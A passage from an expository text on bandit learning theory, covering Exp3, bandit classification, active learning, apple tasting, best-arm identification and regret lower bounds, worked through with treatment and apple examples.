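Adding each observed loss to the total for the action taken, and leaving the other totals unchanged, does not solve the problem, because an action taken more often also collects losses more often. The two treatments fail with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. If 90 per cent of patients get the better one, its total rises by 0.36 per patient on average and the worse one's by 0.05, so the better treatment looks seven times as bad. Hedge then shifts probability towards the worse treatment until the two totals rise at the same rate, which happens when five in nine patients get the better treatment. Over 10,000 patients, the doctor loses about 445 recoveries, almost the same number as with Robbins's stay-or-switch rule.

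Importance weighting corrects for how often the learner takes each action. It divides the observed loss by the probability with which the learner took that action:

estimate of ℓ(a) = ℓ(a)/p(a) if the learner took a, and 0 otherwise

If the learner takes an action one time in ten, each loss it observes there counts ten times over, to stand in for the nine rounds it missed. On average the estimate is exactly right. Given everything that has happened so far, the learner takes action a with probability p(a), so the expected value of the estimate is

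p(a) × ℓ(a)/p(a) + (1 − p(a)) × 0 = ℓ(a)

This holds for every possible past, so it holds overall. It requires p(a) to be above zero, which is always the case because exponential weights never reach zero. Running Hedge on these estimates instead of the true losses gives Exp3 (short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation"), which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002.

The estimates are right on average, but each one is very noisy. The expected square of the estimate is p(a) × (ℓ(a)/p(a))² = ℓ(a)²/p(a), so its variance is ℓ(a)² × (1/p(a) − 1). For an action with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.01, the estimate is 50 about once in a hundred rounds and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 5. This noise could be a problem because a learner that is doing well gives its bad actions very small probabilities.

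What rescues Exp3 is that the regret bound doesn't contain the squared estimates on their own. It weights each one by the action's probability, and the two probabilities cancel:

Σ p(a) × ℓ(a)²/p(a) = Σ ℓ(a)² ≤ K

An estimate with a huge variance belongs to an action that the learner rarely takes, so it does little harm. Seldin reports that this step is known as "the bandit magic". The rest of Hedge's proof carries over, since it requires only that the losses are never negative. Each round now adds up to K to the last sum instead of up to 1, and the bound becomes

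expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2

With the best η this is √(2KT ln K), or 679 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

### What the hidden outcomes cost

Comparing the regret bounds of 107 and 679 overstates the effect of bandit feedback, because they come from different analyses. The bound of 107 relies on Hoeffding's lemma, which works only for quantities with a fixed range. The lemma doesn't help with Exp3, whose estimates can be as large as 1/p(a). Using the same analysis for both gives 215 with full feedback and 679 with bandit feedback, a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

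The factor grows with the number of actions. For 10,000 rounds the guarantees are:

| Number of actions | Hedge, sharper analysis | Hedge, same analysis as Exp3 | Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 118 | 167 |
| 10 | 107 | 215 | 679 |
| 100 | 152 | 303 | 3,035 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 372 | no use |

(With 1,000 actions, Exp3's bound exceeds 10,000, which is the most that any learner could lose.)

With full feedback, the regret bound depends on the number of actions, K, only through its logarithm. The learner sees a result for every action in every round, so extra actions only raise the chance that a bad one looks good by luck. With bandit feedback, the learner sees one result per round, so the T observations are divided among K actions. For the bound to fall to 0.01 per round, Hedge, which uses full feedback, needs about 11,500 rounds with ten actions and 34,500 with a thousand. Exp3, which uses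 bandit feedback, needs about 460,000 and 138 million.

A small part of this is specific to Exp3. Seldin mentions a later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, that removes the factor √(ln K), but no bandit method can avoid the growth with √K.

Exp3 contains no explicit instruction to explore. Seldin explains that it explores anyway because it works with losses. Taking an action can only raise that action's estimated total loss, while the other totals stay the same. The action's probability therefore falls or stays level, so the learner can't get stuck on it. With rewards, every success makes the chosen action more likely, so the original Exp3, which used rewards, had to give every action a small fixed extra probability in each round.

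Protection against an adversary is worthwhile only if the outcomes might shift. With two treatments, Exp3 guarantees a regret of at most 167 on any sequence. If success rates are fixed at 0.5 and 0.6, the simple plans of the previous section have an average regret between 17 and 36, though they used knowledge of the gap between the rates. Deterministic bandit rules that assume fixed distributions are also less fragile than the worst case suggests. Seldin asks students to construct a sequence that defeats one such rule, UCB1, but adds that UCB1 is fairly robust unless somebody designs the sequence specifically against it.

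Hidden outcomes also make it harder to choose between models. In supervised learning, a practitioner who doesn't know how complex a model to use can fit several and compare them all on the same held-out data, with a penalty that grows only logarithmically. Zhu (2023) proves in *Interactive Machine Learning* that a learner trying to minimise regret under partial feedback must instead incur a polynomial penalty to adapt. Under partial feedback, a reward is direct evidence only about models that would have recommended the action taken.

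### Classification with only "right" or "wrong"

Hedge and Exp3 choose among a fixed list of actions. Bandit multiclass classification allows a more direct comparison with supervised learning, because it is ordinary classification except that the learner predicts one of K labels for each example and finds out only whether it was right. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) describes a human rater who looks at an image and the program's answer and says whether the answer is correct. This can be much easier than picking the right label from a long list. Sometimes this limited feedback is all that is available. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical pandemic in which each patient responds to exactly one of the available drugs, so giving someone a drug shows only whether that drug works for them.

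In this version of the problem, the learner is judged only on the accuracy of its final rule. Wrong guesses during training are not penalized, so there is no exploration-exploitation trade-off, and any difficulty beyond that of supervised learning comes only from the missing information. With two labels there is no extra difficulty, because a wrong guess reveals the correct label. With K labels, a random guess is right with probability 1/K, so the learner needs about K rounds to obtain one example with a known label.

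Random guessing therefore needs about K times as many examples as supervised learning. Amit Daniely and colleagues analysed this method in 2011, but they could prove only that any learner needs at least roughly as many examples as in the supervised case, which left a gap of a factor of K. Hanneke and colleagues close this gap, up to logarithmic factors, for problems where at least one candidate rule makes no mistakes.

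In Hanneke and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples a learner needs depends on how many labels are plausible for each type of example. Suppose there are ten types of patient and 100 drugs. For nine of the types, doctors have already narrowed the choice to two drugs, and for the tenth any of the 100 might work. If the learner could see which drug was right, the number of patients it needed would scale with the number of types, which is 10. Guessing at random among all the drugs multiplies this by 100, to 1,000. The bandit DS dimension, which Hanneke and colleagues define, instead adds up the alternatives to the right drug for each type, giving 9 × 1 + 99 = 108. The number of patients required is proportional to this sum divided by the error rate the learner can tolerate, up to logarithmic factors.

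The patient type with 100 possible drugs shows why the learner can't do much better. If it tries c different drugs on such patients and then has to name one, it can be right in at most c + 1 of the 100 possible cases: the c in which one of its trials succeeds, and the one in which it guesses correctly after every trial fails.

Hanneke and colleagues use an algorithm called ListCascade to show that the learner can nearly match this limit. It starts by guessing among all K labels. From the few correct guesses, it learns a rule that gives each example a list of about K/2 labels, and the rule succeeds if the correct label is on the list. The algorithm then guesses only from these lists, learns a rule with lists half as long, and repeats until each list holds a single label. Correct guesses are rare at first, but a rule that may list half the labels takes few examples to learn. Later rules have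 to be more precise, but by then the learner is guessing from shorter lists and is right more often.

When a program already has users, the wrong guesses it makes while learning also count against it. Suppose every image has the same unknown label, one of K possible labels. A learner that sees the label after a mistake makes at most one mistake, while a deterministic learner that is told only that its guess was wrong can make K − 1. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026) derives the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee in a more complicated setting, where the people it classifies can improve their features in response to its rule.

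When a question has more than one right answer, the feedback is even less informative, because a "yes" reveals one correct label and leaves the others unknown. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that if the number of labels is finite, anything learnable from seeing the full set of correct labels is also learnable from right-or-wrong feedback. Learning from right-or-wrong feedback can still require many more examples.

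These results depend on exactly one label being correct, which lets the learner infer from a single success that every other label would have failed. Most bandit problems lack this feature, and Steve Hanneke and colleagues point out that treating classification as a general bandit problem discards this information. The feature also explains why they can find one number that measures the difficulty of every such classification problem, as theorists have long been able to do in supervised learning. No such number exists for bandits in general. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* cites a 2023 result by Hanneke and Liu Yang that, for some bandit problems with many related actions, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that a learner can find a nearly optimal action.

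## How the problem differs from active learning

Unlike a supervised learner, both a bandit learner and an active learner choose their own data. In active learning, the learner starts with many unlabeled examples and decides which ones to have labeled. Each label usually costs the same, and only the accuracy of the final predictor counts, so the learner can explore in every round without giving up reward.

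### Buying labels

Active learning is useful when unlabeled examples are easy to get but labeling them takes a lot of work. Zhu mentions ImageNet, whose roughly 15 million images took 48,940 workers in 167 countries more than two years to label. In *Building Bridges*, Ganti and Gray (2013) distinguish three kinds of active learner. The first generates its own examples and requests labels for them, which can work poorly when people do the labeling. The second receives examples one at a time and decides immediately whether to request a label for each. The third, which they study, has access to a whole pool of unlabeled examples and chooses which ones to have labeled.

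The standard example of how much this freedom can help is learning a threshold. Suppose a fruit buyer measures each apple's firmness on a scale from 0 to 1, and apples are spread evenly along the scale. Every apple above some unknown threshold is good, and every apple below it is bad. A laboratory will test any apple without error for a fixed fee.

The buyer can find the threshold by binary search. She sends an apple with a firmness of 0.5. If it is good, the threshold lies below 0.5, so she sends one at 0.25 next; if it is bad, she sends one at 0.75. Each test halves the interval that could contain the threshold. After ten tests the interval is 1/1,024 long, and any threshold she picks inside it misjudges fewer than one apple in a thousand.

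If she sends apples at random instead, her best guess is the midpoint between the firmest bad apple and the softest good one. She needs about 500 tests before this guess misjudges one apple in a thousand on average, and about 1,500 to be 95 per cent sure that it misjudges no more than that. She learns nothing from most random tests, because she already knows what the result will be. After 500 tests, the next apple has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of falling inside the interval still in doubt.

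Reaching an error rate of ε generally takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. To get from one error in a thousand to one in a million, the buyer needs ten more tests with binary search, but a thousand times as many as before with random sampling.

Errors in the labels reduce this advantage. A single wrong result permanently sends a plain binary search into the wrong half of the interval. If the laboratory errs 20 per cent of the time, independently in each test, the buyer can run every test 15 times and take the majority result. The ten steps then require 150 tests, and she has about a 96 per cent chance of getting them all right. But repetition works less well if the results get closer to a coin toss near the threshold, where the search runs most of its tests. Zhu cites a classical lower bound showing that when labels are noisy enough, active learning is no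 better than random sampling. He avoids this limit by letting the final predictor abstain on uncertain cases, with a loss slightly below that of a random guess.

Active learning's gains can also be small in practice. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) found that it improved results by only 1 to 4 per cent over random sampling when labels were scarce. Two other methods, making altered copies of the labeled examples and training on the unlabeled examples too, improved results by up to 60 per cent. Adding active learning to these methods improved results further.

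### What a query costs

The laboratory charges the buyer the same fee for every apple, good or bad. A doctor who tries a treatment incurs regret equal to that treatment's gap, which is 0 for the best treatment and 0.1 for the worse of the two in the running example. She doesn't know which value applies, and she tries the treatment to find out.

This changes which data the learner should collect. The buyer has no reason to send an apple for testing if she can already predict its quality, so she concentrates on the ones she is unsure about. But the doctor should give most patients the treatment that looks best, even once she is fairly sure of its success rate, because if she is right that it is best, the other treatment is less likely to work for each patient who gets it.

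Another difference appears when Ganti and Gray try to turn active learning into a bandit problem, with each candidate prediction rule as an action. The learner receives no reward for choosing a rule. It receives the label of one example, which it can use to score every rule at once. Their algorithm therefore uses labels to make its estimates of the rules' performance less uncertain. It is more likely to request labels for examples on which its current rule seems to do badly, and it corrects for this uneven sampling by importance weighting, as Exp3 does.

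### Apple tasting

Without a laboratory, the buyer can only find out whether an apple is good by tasting it. If she discards it, she never finds out. Both tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one count as mistakes.

| | The apple is good | The apple is bad |
|---|---|---|
| She tastes it | No loss, and she learns the label | One mistake, and she learns the label |
| She discards it | One mistake, and she learns nothing | No loss, and she learns nothing |

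David Helmbold and colleagues first studied this problem, called apple tasting, in 2000. It is a special case of partial monitoring, a general framework for limited feedback. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), Raman, Subedi and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Users see the messages it lets through and can report errors, but they often don't check the ones it marks as spam.

Apple tasting lies between active learning and the bandit problem. As in active learning, the buyer is learning a rule that predicts labels, and she can use each label to check every candidate rule. But getting a label counts as a mistake if the apple is bad and carries no penalty if it is good, so the penalty depends on the label she is trying to learn.

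Raman and colleagues show how fast the learner's mistakes accumulate when an adversary picks the apples and their order, and at least one rule in a known set is always right. The smallest possible expected number of mistakes over T rounds either stays below a constant, grows as √T, or grows in proportion to T. If the learner saw every label, the √T rate would not occur.

With any finite set of rules, the number of mistakes is bounded by a constant. The buyer tastes an apple whenever at least one remaining rule says it is good, so she never discards a good one. Each bad apple she tastes eliminates at least one rule, so with 50 rules she makes at most 49 mistakes, however long she continues. Some infinite sets also have a constant bound. If exactly one variety of apple is bad, she can taste everything until she comes across it, and makes only one mistake.

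The problem becomes much harder if that example is reversed, so that exactly one variety is good out of an unlimited number. If the buyer saw every label, she could discard everything until the good variety turned up and make only one mistake. If she sees labels only for what she tastes, the same strategy would have her discard the good variety forever. If she tastes every new variety instead, the adversary can keep sending new bad ones, and she makes a mistake on each.

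*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) describes a compromise in which the taster tries a variety only after discarding it √T times. Over T = 10,000 rounds, she discards each variety 100 times and tastes it the next time it appears. She misses the good variety at most 100 times. A bad variety has to appear 101 times before she tastes it, so she tastes at most 99 bad varieties. She therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes in total, and no strategy can make the number of mistakes grow more slowly than √T.

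Thresholds give the worst rate because the adversary can keep offering the apple at the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold, and toss a coin to decide whether it is good. Even if the buyer sees every label, she expects to be wrong half the time, or 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds. These midpoint apples helped her most when she could send them to a laboratory, but they are also the ones she is least able to judge herself.

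These rates allow the buyer to randomise, which can matter a great deal when no rule is perfect. Chase and Mehalel describe an adversary that exploits a buyer who doesn't randomise. Suppose she has 10,000 rounds and many advisers, one of whom makes at most 100 mistakes. The adversary divides the rounds into ten phases of 1,000, and in each phase only one adviser, a different one each time, calls the apples good. Every apple she tastes is bad. If she tastes more than 100 in every phase, she makes more than 1,000 mistakes. If she tastes 100 or fewer in some phase, the adversary can make all the apples she discards in that phase good. She is then wrong in all 1,000 rounds of that phase, while that phase's adviser is wrong at most 100 times overall. As with Hedge, randomising prevents this and keeps her mistakes to the order of a few hundred, ignoring logarithmic factors.

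### Choosing the order of the apples

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (November 2026) let the buyer see all n apples at the start and decide which to judge next, instead of having to judge them in the worst possible order. They also give the example of a company choosing which job applicants to interview. When some rule is always right, they find four possible growth rates for the number of mistakes: constant, growing without limit but no faster than log n, √n up to logarithmic factors, and proportional to n.

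Thresholds change from the hardest case to one of the easiest. The buyer starts with the firmest apple and works down, tasting each one until she finds a bad one, and then discards the rest. She makes at most one mistake however many apples there are. Binary search would be worse. With 10,000 apples it needs up to 14 tastings, and about half would be of bad apples if the threshold could be anywhere. Working down from the top may take thousands of tastings, but only the last can be a mistake. The best way to learn the threshold therefore depends on whether she wants to minimize the number of labels or the number of bad apples she tastes.

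Choosing the order doesn't always help. Devale and colleagues consider a market with d varieties and d apples of each, in which at most one variety is good. With 100 varieties, the buyer can discard everything and risk missing 100 good apples, or taste one apple of each variety until she finds the good one. The adversary makes a randomly chosen variety good with probability 200/301, and otherwise makes every apple bad. Both plans then average about 66 mistakes, and giving up partway through the varieties leads to more. Since the varieties look equally promising at the start, no order is better than another.

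### Finding the best action

Best-arm identification is active learning with actions in place of unlabeled examples. The learner tries actions, sees a reward after each one, and then recommends one action. Its score is the simple regret, the gap in expected reward between the best action and the one it recommends. If a doctor tests two treatments and recommends the one that succeeds with probability 0.5 when the other succeeds with probability 0.6, her simple regret is 0.1, however many patients recovered during the trial.

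*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. When patients with a severe disease take part, the trial is also their treatment, so how they fare during it matters. When a company compares several formulas for a skin cream, it cares about the one it will sell, and a poor formula costs no more to test than a good one. The work began with computer Go, where a program simulates possible moves before it plays one, and a bad move takes as much time to simulate as a good one.

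The problem has two main versions. In the fixed-budget version, the learner has a set number of trials and tries to make its recommendation as good as possible. In the fixed-confidence version, it must find the best action with a set probability, such as 95 per cent, in as few trials as possible.

For two actions, trying each equally often is a reasonable start. Bubeck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that after m trials of each, the worse action has the higher average with probability at most e^(−mΔ²), where Δ is the gap. With a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 1,000 patients, that probability is at most 0.7 per cent, so the expected simple regret is at most 0.0007. Testing 600 patients is enough to be 95 per cent sure of choosing the better action. If the doctor doesn't know the gap, she has to decide from the results when to stop.

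The two versions treat small gaps differently. When the gap is 0.01, the same 95 per cent confidence guarantee requires 60,000 patients, but a wrong recommendation has a simple regret of only 0.01.

### Why very low regret makes for a worse recommendation

A rule that collects a lot of reward while learning must take the best action most of the time, so its final recommendation is also good, up to a point. If the learner picks one of its past rounds at random and recommends the action it took then, its expected simple regret is its regret divided by the number of rounds. For example, a regret of 36 over 10,000 rounds gives an expected simple regret of 0.0036.

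But Bubeck and colleagues prove that pushing regret very low limits how good the recommendation can become. Suppose that for every set of success probabilities, a rule's expected regret over n rounds is at most C × ε(n), where ε(n) is some function of the number of rounds and C can depend on the probabilities. Take any three or more actions whose success probabilities are all different and all below 1. Then, for at least one order of listing these actions,

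expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n))

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that doesn't depend on n. This holds however the learner turns its data into a recommendation.

The best rules have regret of order ln n. Putting ε(n) = ln n into the formula gives a limit proportional to n^(−D), so doubling the number of rounds divides this limit by a fixed number. A learner that tries all actions equally often has regret proportional to n, but its simple regret can shrink exponentially, as in the formula for two treatments.

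A low-regret rule can miss the best action because it gives up quickly on an action that keeps failing. Suppose a doctor has 10,000 patients and three treatments that succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the best one has failed every time so far. The results look just as they would if that treatment never worked and the second were the best. Each further use of it would then lose half a recovery on average, so a rule with low regret in all cases can allow only a few. Suppose it allows nine, which is about ln 10,000. The best treatment fails all nine times with probability 0.4⁹, or about one in 3,800, and the doctor then recommends something else. If she had divided the patients equally among the treatments, the chance of a wrong recommendation would be less than one in 100 trillion, but she would have lost 1,000 recoveries on average compared with giving everyone the best treatment.

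A rule could still recommend the failed treatment and be right, so the proof considers cases where the worst treatment has also failed every time. The data then can't be used to tell the best treatment from the worst, and a rule that favours one of them is wrong when the two are swapped. The theorem therefore guarantees a high simple regret for at least one order of the actions, but not necessarily for all of them.

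The theorem matters mainly for very long trials. With many actions and a moderate number of rounds, equal division wastes most rounds on plainly bad actions. Bubeck and colleagues simulated problems with 20 actions, 10,000 times each, and found that UCB, a rule designed for low regret, gave better recommendations than equal division at moderate lengths. Equal division should eventually overtake UCB, but they never observed this because by then the simple regret was too small for the computer to measure.

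They also show how to turn a good identification method into a way of earning rewards. The learner explores one round and then uses its current recommendation once, explores another round and uses the new recommendation twice, and so on. Over 10,000 rounds it explores only about 140 times. If its simple regret tends to zero, so does its average regret per round. Like explore-then-commit, though, this method doesn't give the lowest possible regret.

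### Combining the objectives

Many trials have to produce a reliable answer and also treat their participants well. Yang, Tan and Jin (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, seek to identify the best action with a set confidence, 1 − δ, while keeping regret as low as possible until the learner stops. For the treatments that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, their lower bound implies that a learner with 99 per cent confidence loses at least 22 recoveries. The stopping rule described earlier, which waits until one treatment is 15 recoveries ahead, lost only 17 and was wrong less often than 99 per cent confidence allows. But that rule relied on knowing the gap between the success rates, whereas Yang and colleagues require the confidence to hold whatever the rates are.

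A second result is that a learner can't have both the lowest regret and a short trial. As the required chance of error δ shrinks, the shortest trials grow in proportion to log(1/δ), and any rule that reaches the lowest regret needs trials that grow faster. Using the better treatment loses no recoveries, so the doctor can save recoveries by measuring its success rate very precisely and testing the worse one less. By a normal approximation, 99 per cent confidence with equal groups takes about 450 patients on each treatment and loses 45 recoveries. She could give the worse treatment to only 250 patients, but would then need about 2,250 on the better one. That saves 20 recoveries but makes the trial nearly three times as long.

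The experimenter doesn't know in advance which treatment is better. Yang and colleagues propose an algorithm, Double KL-UCB, which picks two candidate actions in each round using two different optimistic estimates, then chooses between them at random. Its regret approaches the lower bound as δ tends to zero, and its trials are only slightly longer than the shortest possible.

If time also matters, it has to be weighed against regret. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) adds c times the length of the experiment to the regret, and shows that varying c traces out the best available combinations of length and regret. In the example, the shorter trial has 1,600 fewer patients and loses 20 more recoveries, so it is better if the delay and expense of each additional patient outweigh 0.0125 recoveries.

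Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, study trials in which every observation costs the same amount. For example, a firm pays a fixed amount each time it shows an advertisement to a focus group, then chooses one advertisement to run. It wants to minimise its simple regret plus the total cost of the showings. It doesn't have to choose a budget or a confidence level beforehand, and sometimes the best plan is not to test at all.

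Suppose two advertisements lead to a sale with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. If the firm guesses which is better, its expected simple regret is 0.05. Showing each one once lowers this only to 0.045. If each showing costs 0.01, in the same units, the firm does better to guess, because the two showings cost 0.02 and reduce regret by only 0.005. If each showing costs 0.0001, a test with about 120 showings lowers the sum of expected regret and testing cost to about 0.025.

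The firm doesn't know the gap, so it can't calculate this beforehand. Harding and Kandasamy's algorithm, DBCARE, shows every remaining advertisement once per round and drops any that are clearly worse. It also limits the number of showings based on their cost, and picks the current leader if it reaches the limit. They prove it comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible result in nearly all cases. The main exception is simple regret with very small gaps, where guessing can do better.

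Sometimes the learner needs to know how good every action is, not only which is best. In *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues, 2017), the motivating example is an educational game whose designers want to compare teaching strategies accurately without giving students a bad experience. The learner tries to maximize w times the average reward minus (1 − w) times the average estimation error, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The error is multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds, so the ideal share of rounds for each action doesn't depend on how long the experiment lasts.

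With the two treatments, about 46 per cent of patients get the worse one when w = 0.5, and about 24 per cent when w = 0.9. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of patients, which would be a failure if only recoveries counted. The algorithm, ForcingBalance, sets a minimum number of trials for every action, which grows as the square root of the number of rounds. If an action has fallen below the minimum, the algorithm tries it. Otherwise it estimates the ideal division of trials and takes the action furthest below its share. Erraqabi and colleagues prove that the algorithm's shortfall from the ideal shrinks about as fast as when a learner pursues either aim alone.

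The more recent *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) maps the trade-off without fixing a weight, by comparing regret with the largest error in the estimated difference between any two actions. More precision means more regret. If the doctor already knows the better treatment's success rate, giving the worse one to 100 patients leads to 10 fewer recoveries and measures the difference with a standard error of 0.05. Halving that error takes 400 patients and leads to 40 fewer recoveries.

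In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) extend the analysis to learners that take several basic actions at once. They find that more detailed feedback improves the available trade-offs, mostly by making the estimates more accurate.

### Telling which objective applies

A practical test is to imagine that the learner takes a bad action one more time and still reaches the same final decision. What that extra trial costs usually identifies the objective:

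| Cost of one more trial of a bad action | What happens afterwards | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its gap | Learning and use continue together | Regret | Headlines on a news site |
| Its gap | The learner must name the best action with a set confidence | Regret up to the moment of stopping | Treatments for a severe disease |
| One trial from a fixed budget | The learner recommends one action | Simple regret | Formulas for a skin cream |
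| The same fee as for a good action | The learner may stop at any time and recommend one action | Simple regret plus fees | Advertisements shown to a focus group |
| Its gap | Later decisions need accurate estimates of every action | A weighted sum of reward and estimation error | Teaching strategies in a game |

In both active learning and apple tasting, the learner trains a predictor instead of choosing an action. Every label carries the same penalty in active learning, but in apple tasting only the labels of bad items carry one.

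In some problems, both regret and simple regret matter, because the outcomes during the trial count but many more people will be treated according to the recommendation. The doctor can then multiply the simple regret by the number of later patients and add the regret during the trial. With 10,000 later patients, the explore-then-commit trial with 550 patients is still better than the one with 1,842. With a million later patients, the shorter trial loses more than 900 recoveries and the longer one loses about 93.

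## How much regret no method can avoid

Explore-then-commit and Exp3 have upper bounds on regret, which limit how much those two rules can lose, whereas a lower bound limits how well any rule can do. Bandit feedback has two standard lower bounds, one growing as √(KT) and the other only as ln T. Both are correct, and both depend on how many trials it takes to tell two similar problems apart.

### Measuring evidence

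Suppose a treatment succeeds with probability 0.5, and a doctor wants to rule out that the true figure is 0.6. A failure is 1.25 times as likely under 0.5 as under 0.6, and a success is 1.2 times as likely under 0.6 as under 0.5. Failures therefore count for the truth slightly more than successes count against it. If she takes logarithms, so that the ratios from successive patients add up instead of multiplying, the evidence she gains per patient is on average

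0.5 × ln 1.25 − 0.5 × ln 1.2 ≈ 0.0204

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. For a true success probability p and an alternative q, it is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero only when p and q are equal. When both are near one half, it is roughly 2(p − q)², so each patient contributes only about 0.0002 toward distinguishing 0.50 from 0.51.

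When two bandit problems differ only in the success probability of one action, only trials of that action help to tell them apart. The total evidence is therefore the average number of such trials times the divergence. Foster and Rakhlin show that the learner's choices add no further evidence, because a rule reacts to the same results in the same way in either problem. If the total evidence is small, any rule must behave almost identically in both.

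### The worst case for a given horizon

Suppose a learner has ten actions and 10,000 rounds, and every action succeeds with probability 1/2. The learner can't lose anything by choosing one action over another. Because the ten actions share 10,000 rounds, at least one gets 1,000 trials or fewer on average. If that action's success probability rises by a small amount ε and the others stay the same, the learner loses ε every time it takes one of the other nine.

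Whether it notices the change depends on ε. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that the share of rounds a rule gives to an action can differ between the two problems by at most √(evidence/2). The evidence is at most about 1,000 × 2ε², so the learner gives the raised action at most a share of

0.1 + ε√1,000

With ε = 0.0142 this is 0.55. The learner therefore takes a worse action in at least 45 per cent of the rounds, and its regret is at least 0.45 × 10,000 × 0.0142, or about 64. The learner would notice a larger ε more easily, and would lose less per round with a smaller one.

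The same steps work for any K and T. Some action gets at most T/K trials, too few to reliably detect a gap of order √(K/T). A learner that misses this gap for a large part of the T rounds has regret of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) contains a proof along these lines.

Which problem is difficult depends on the rule. A learner that always tries action 3 first and most often will do well if action 3 is the raised one, so the choice of which action to raise in the proof depends on how the rule divides its rounds among the actions. Every rule therefore does badly on some problem.

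*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a version that holds for every horizon T and every number of actions K from two upwards. The worst-case regret is at least a twentieth of √(KT) or of T, whichever is smaller. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds this is 16, weaker than the 64 above, while Exp3 guarantees regret of at most 679. The lower bounds establish how regret must grow, but leave a wide range for its actual size.

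### The Lai-Robbins bound for a fixed problem

Robbins's forced-toss rule of 1952 brought the average loss per toss down to zero, but he didn't know the smallest regret a rule could achieve. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts how he and Tze Leung Lai settled the question for long horizons in 1985. On a fixed problem, as T grows, the regret of any consistently good rule is at least about

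ln T × sum over inferior actions of Δ(a) / kl(μ(a), μ*)

A rule is "consistently good" if, on every problem, the number of times it takes each inferior action grows more slowly than any positive power of T. This excludes a rule such as "always give the second treatment", which has no regret if that treatment is best and regret proportional to T otherwise.

The logarithm arises because a good rule must also do well on other problems. Suppose the two treatments succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and compare this with an alternative in which the first succeeds slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. In the alternative, a good rule must give the first treatment to nearly everyone, so its chance of abandoning that treatment early must be roughly 1/T. The rule must still abandon the first treatment in the original problem, and distinguishing the two cases this reliably takes evidence of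 about ln T. Only patients who receive the first treatment provide that evidence, 0.0204 each.

For 10,000 patients, ln T is 9.21, so the formula gives 9.21/0.0204, or about 451 patients on the worse treatment. Each of these assignments lowers the expected number of recoveries by 0.1, so the regret is about 45 recoveries. The coefficient of ln T in the regret is 0.1/0.0204, or about 4.9, so ten times as many patients would add only about 11 lost recoveries.

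A very bad action adds little to the regret because the learner can rule it out quickly. If a third treatment succeeds 20 per cent of the time, each use loses 0.4 recoveries on average. But its divergence from 0.6 is 0.335, so the formula requires only about 28 trials, which add 11 to the regret.

The theorem is asymptotic. It describes how regret grows once T is large enough, and the formula can be far off before then, so a method can lose less than 45 over 10,000 patients. For 100 patients the formula gives 23, although a doctor who gave everyone the worse treatment would lose only 10. Over 10,000 patients, two of the earlier plans that relied on knowing the gap lost only 17 and 36. Rules without that knowledge can also stay below the formula for a long time. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a Bayesian rule, on six actions with success probabilities between 0.005 and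 0.05, and its regret stayed below the formula's value unless the horizon was extremely long.

"Explore First, Exploit Next" divides a learner's progress into three phases. At first the learner has too little data to tell the actions apart, so it uses them about equally and regret grows almost in proportion to time. In the second phase, the differences start to show. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when the learner is confirming what it already believes. The paper also proves that the early phase is unavoidable for any rule that, on every problem, uses the best action at least as often as random choice would. If two treatments have success probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, such a rule must, on average, give the worse one to at least a quarter of the first 600 patients.

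Prior knowledge can remove the bound. If the doctor knows that the best treatment succeeds exactly 60 per cent of the time, the alternative in the argument is impossible. Regret can then stay below a constant no matter how many patients she treats.

### Why both bounds hold

The Lai-Robbins bound keeps the problem fixed while the horizon grows. The worst-case bound fixes the horizon and then looks for the hardest problem. The following table compares the Lai-Robbins formula with the most a learner can lose, for two actions and 10,000 rounds, where the worse action succeeds with probability 0.5:

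| Gap | Lai-Robbins formula | Loss from always taking the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 1,000 |
| 0.03 | 153 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 4,605 | 10 |

For gaps of 0.01 and below, the formula exceeds the largest possible loss, so 10,000 rounds are too few for it to apply. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) makes the same point and recommends guarantees of order √(KT) when actions are very close together. As with explore-then-commit, intermediate gaps are the hardest. The smaller of the formula's value and the largest possible loss peaks at a gap of about 0.021, where both are around 215. With a million rounds, the peak moves to a gap of about 0.0026 and rises to roughly 2,600. The hardest gap therefore depends on the horizon, and regret at that gap grows roughly as √T, while regret on any fixed problem eventually grows only as ln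 T.

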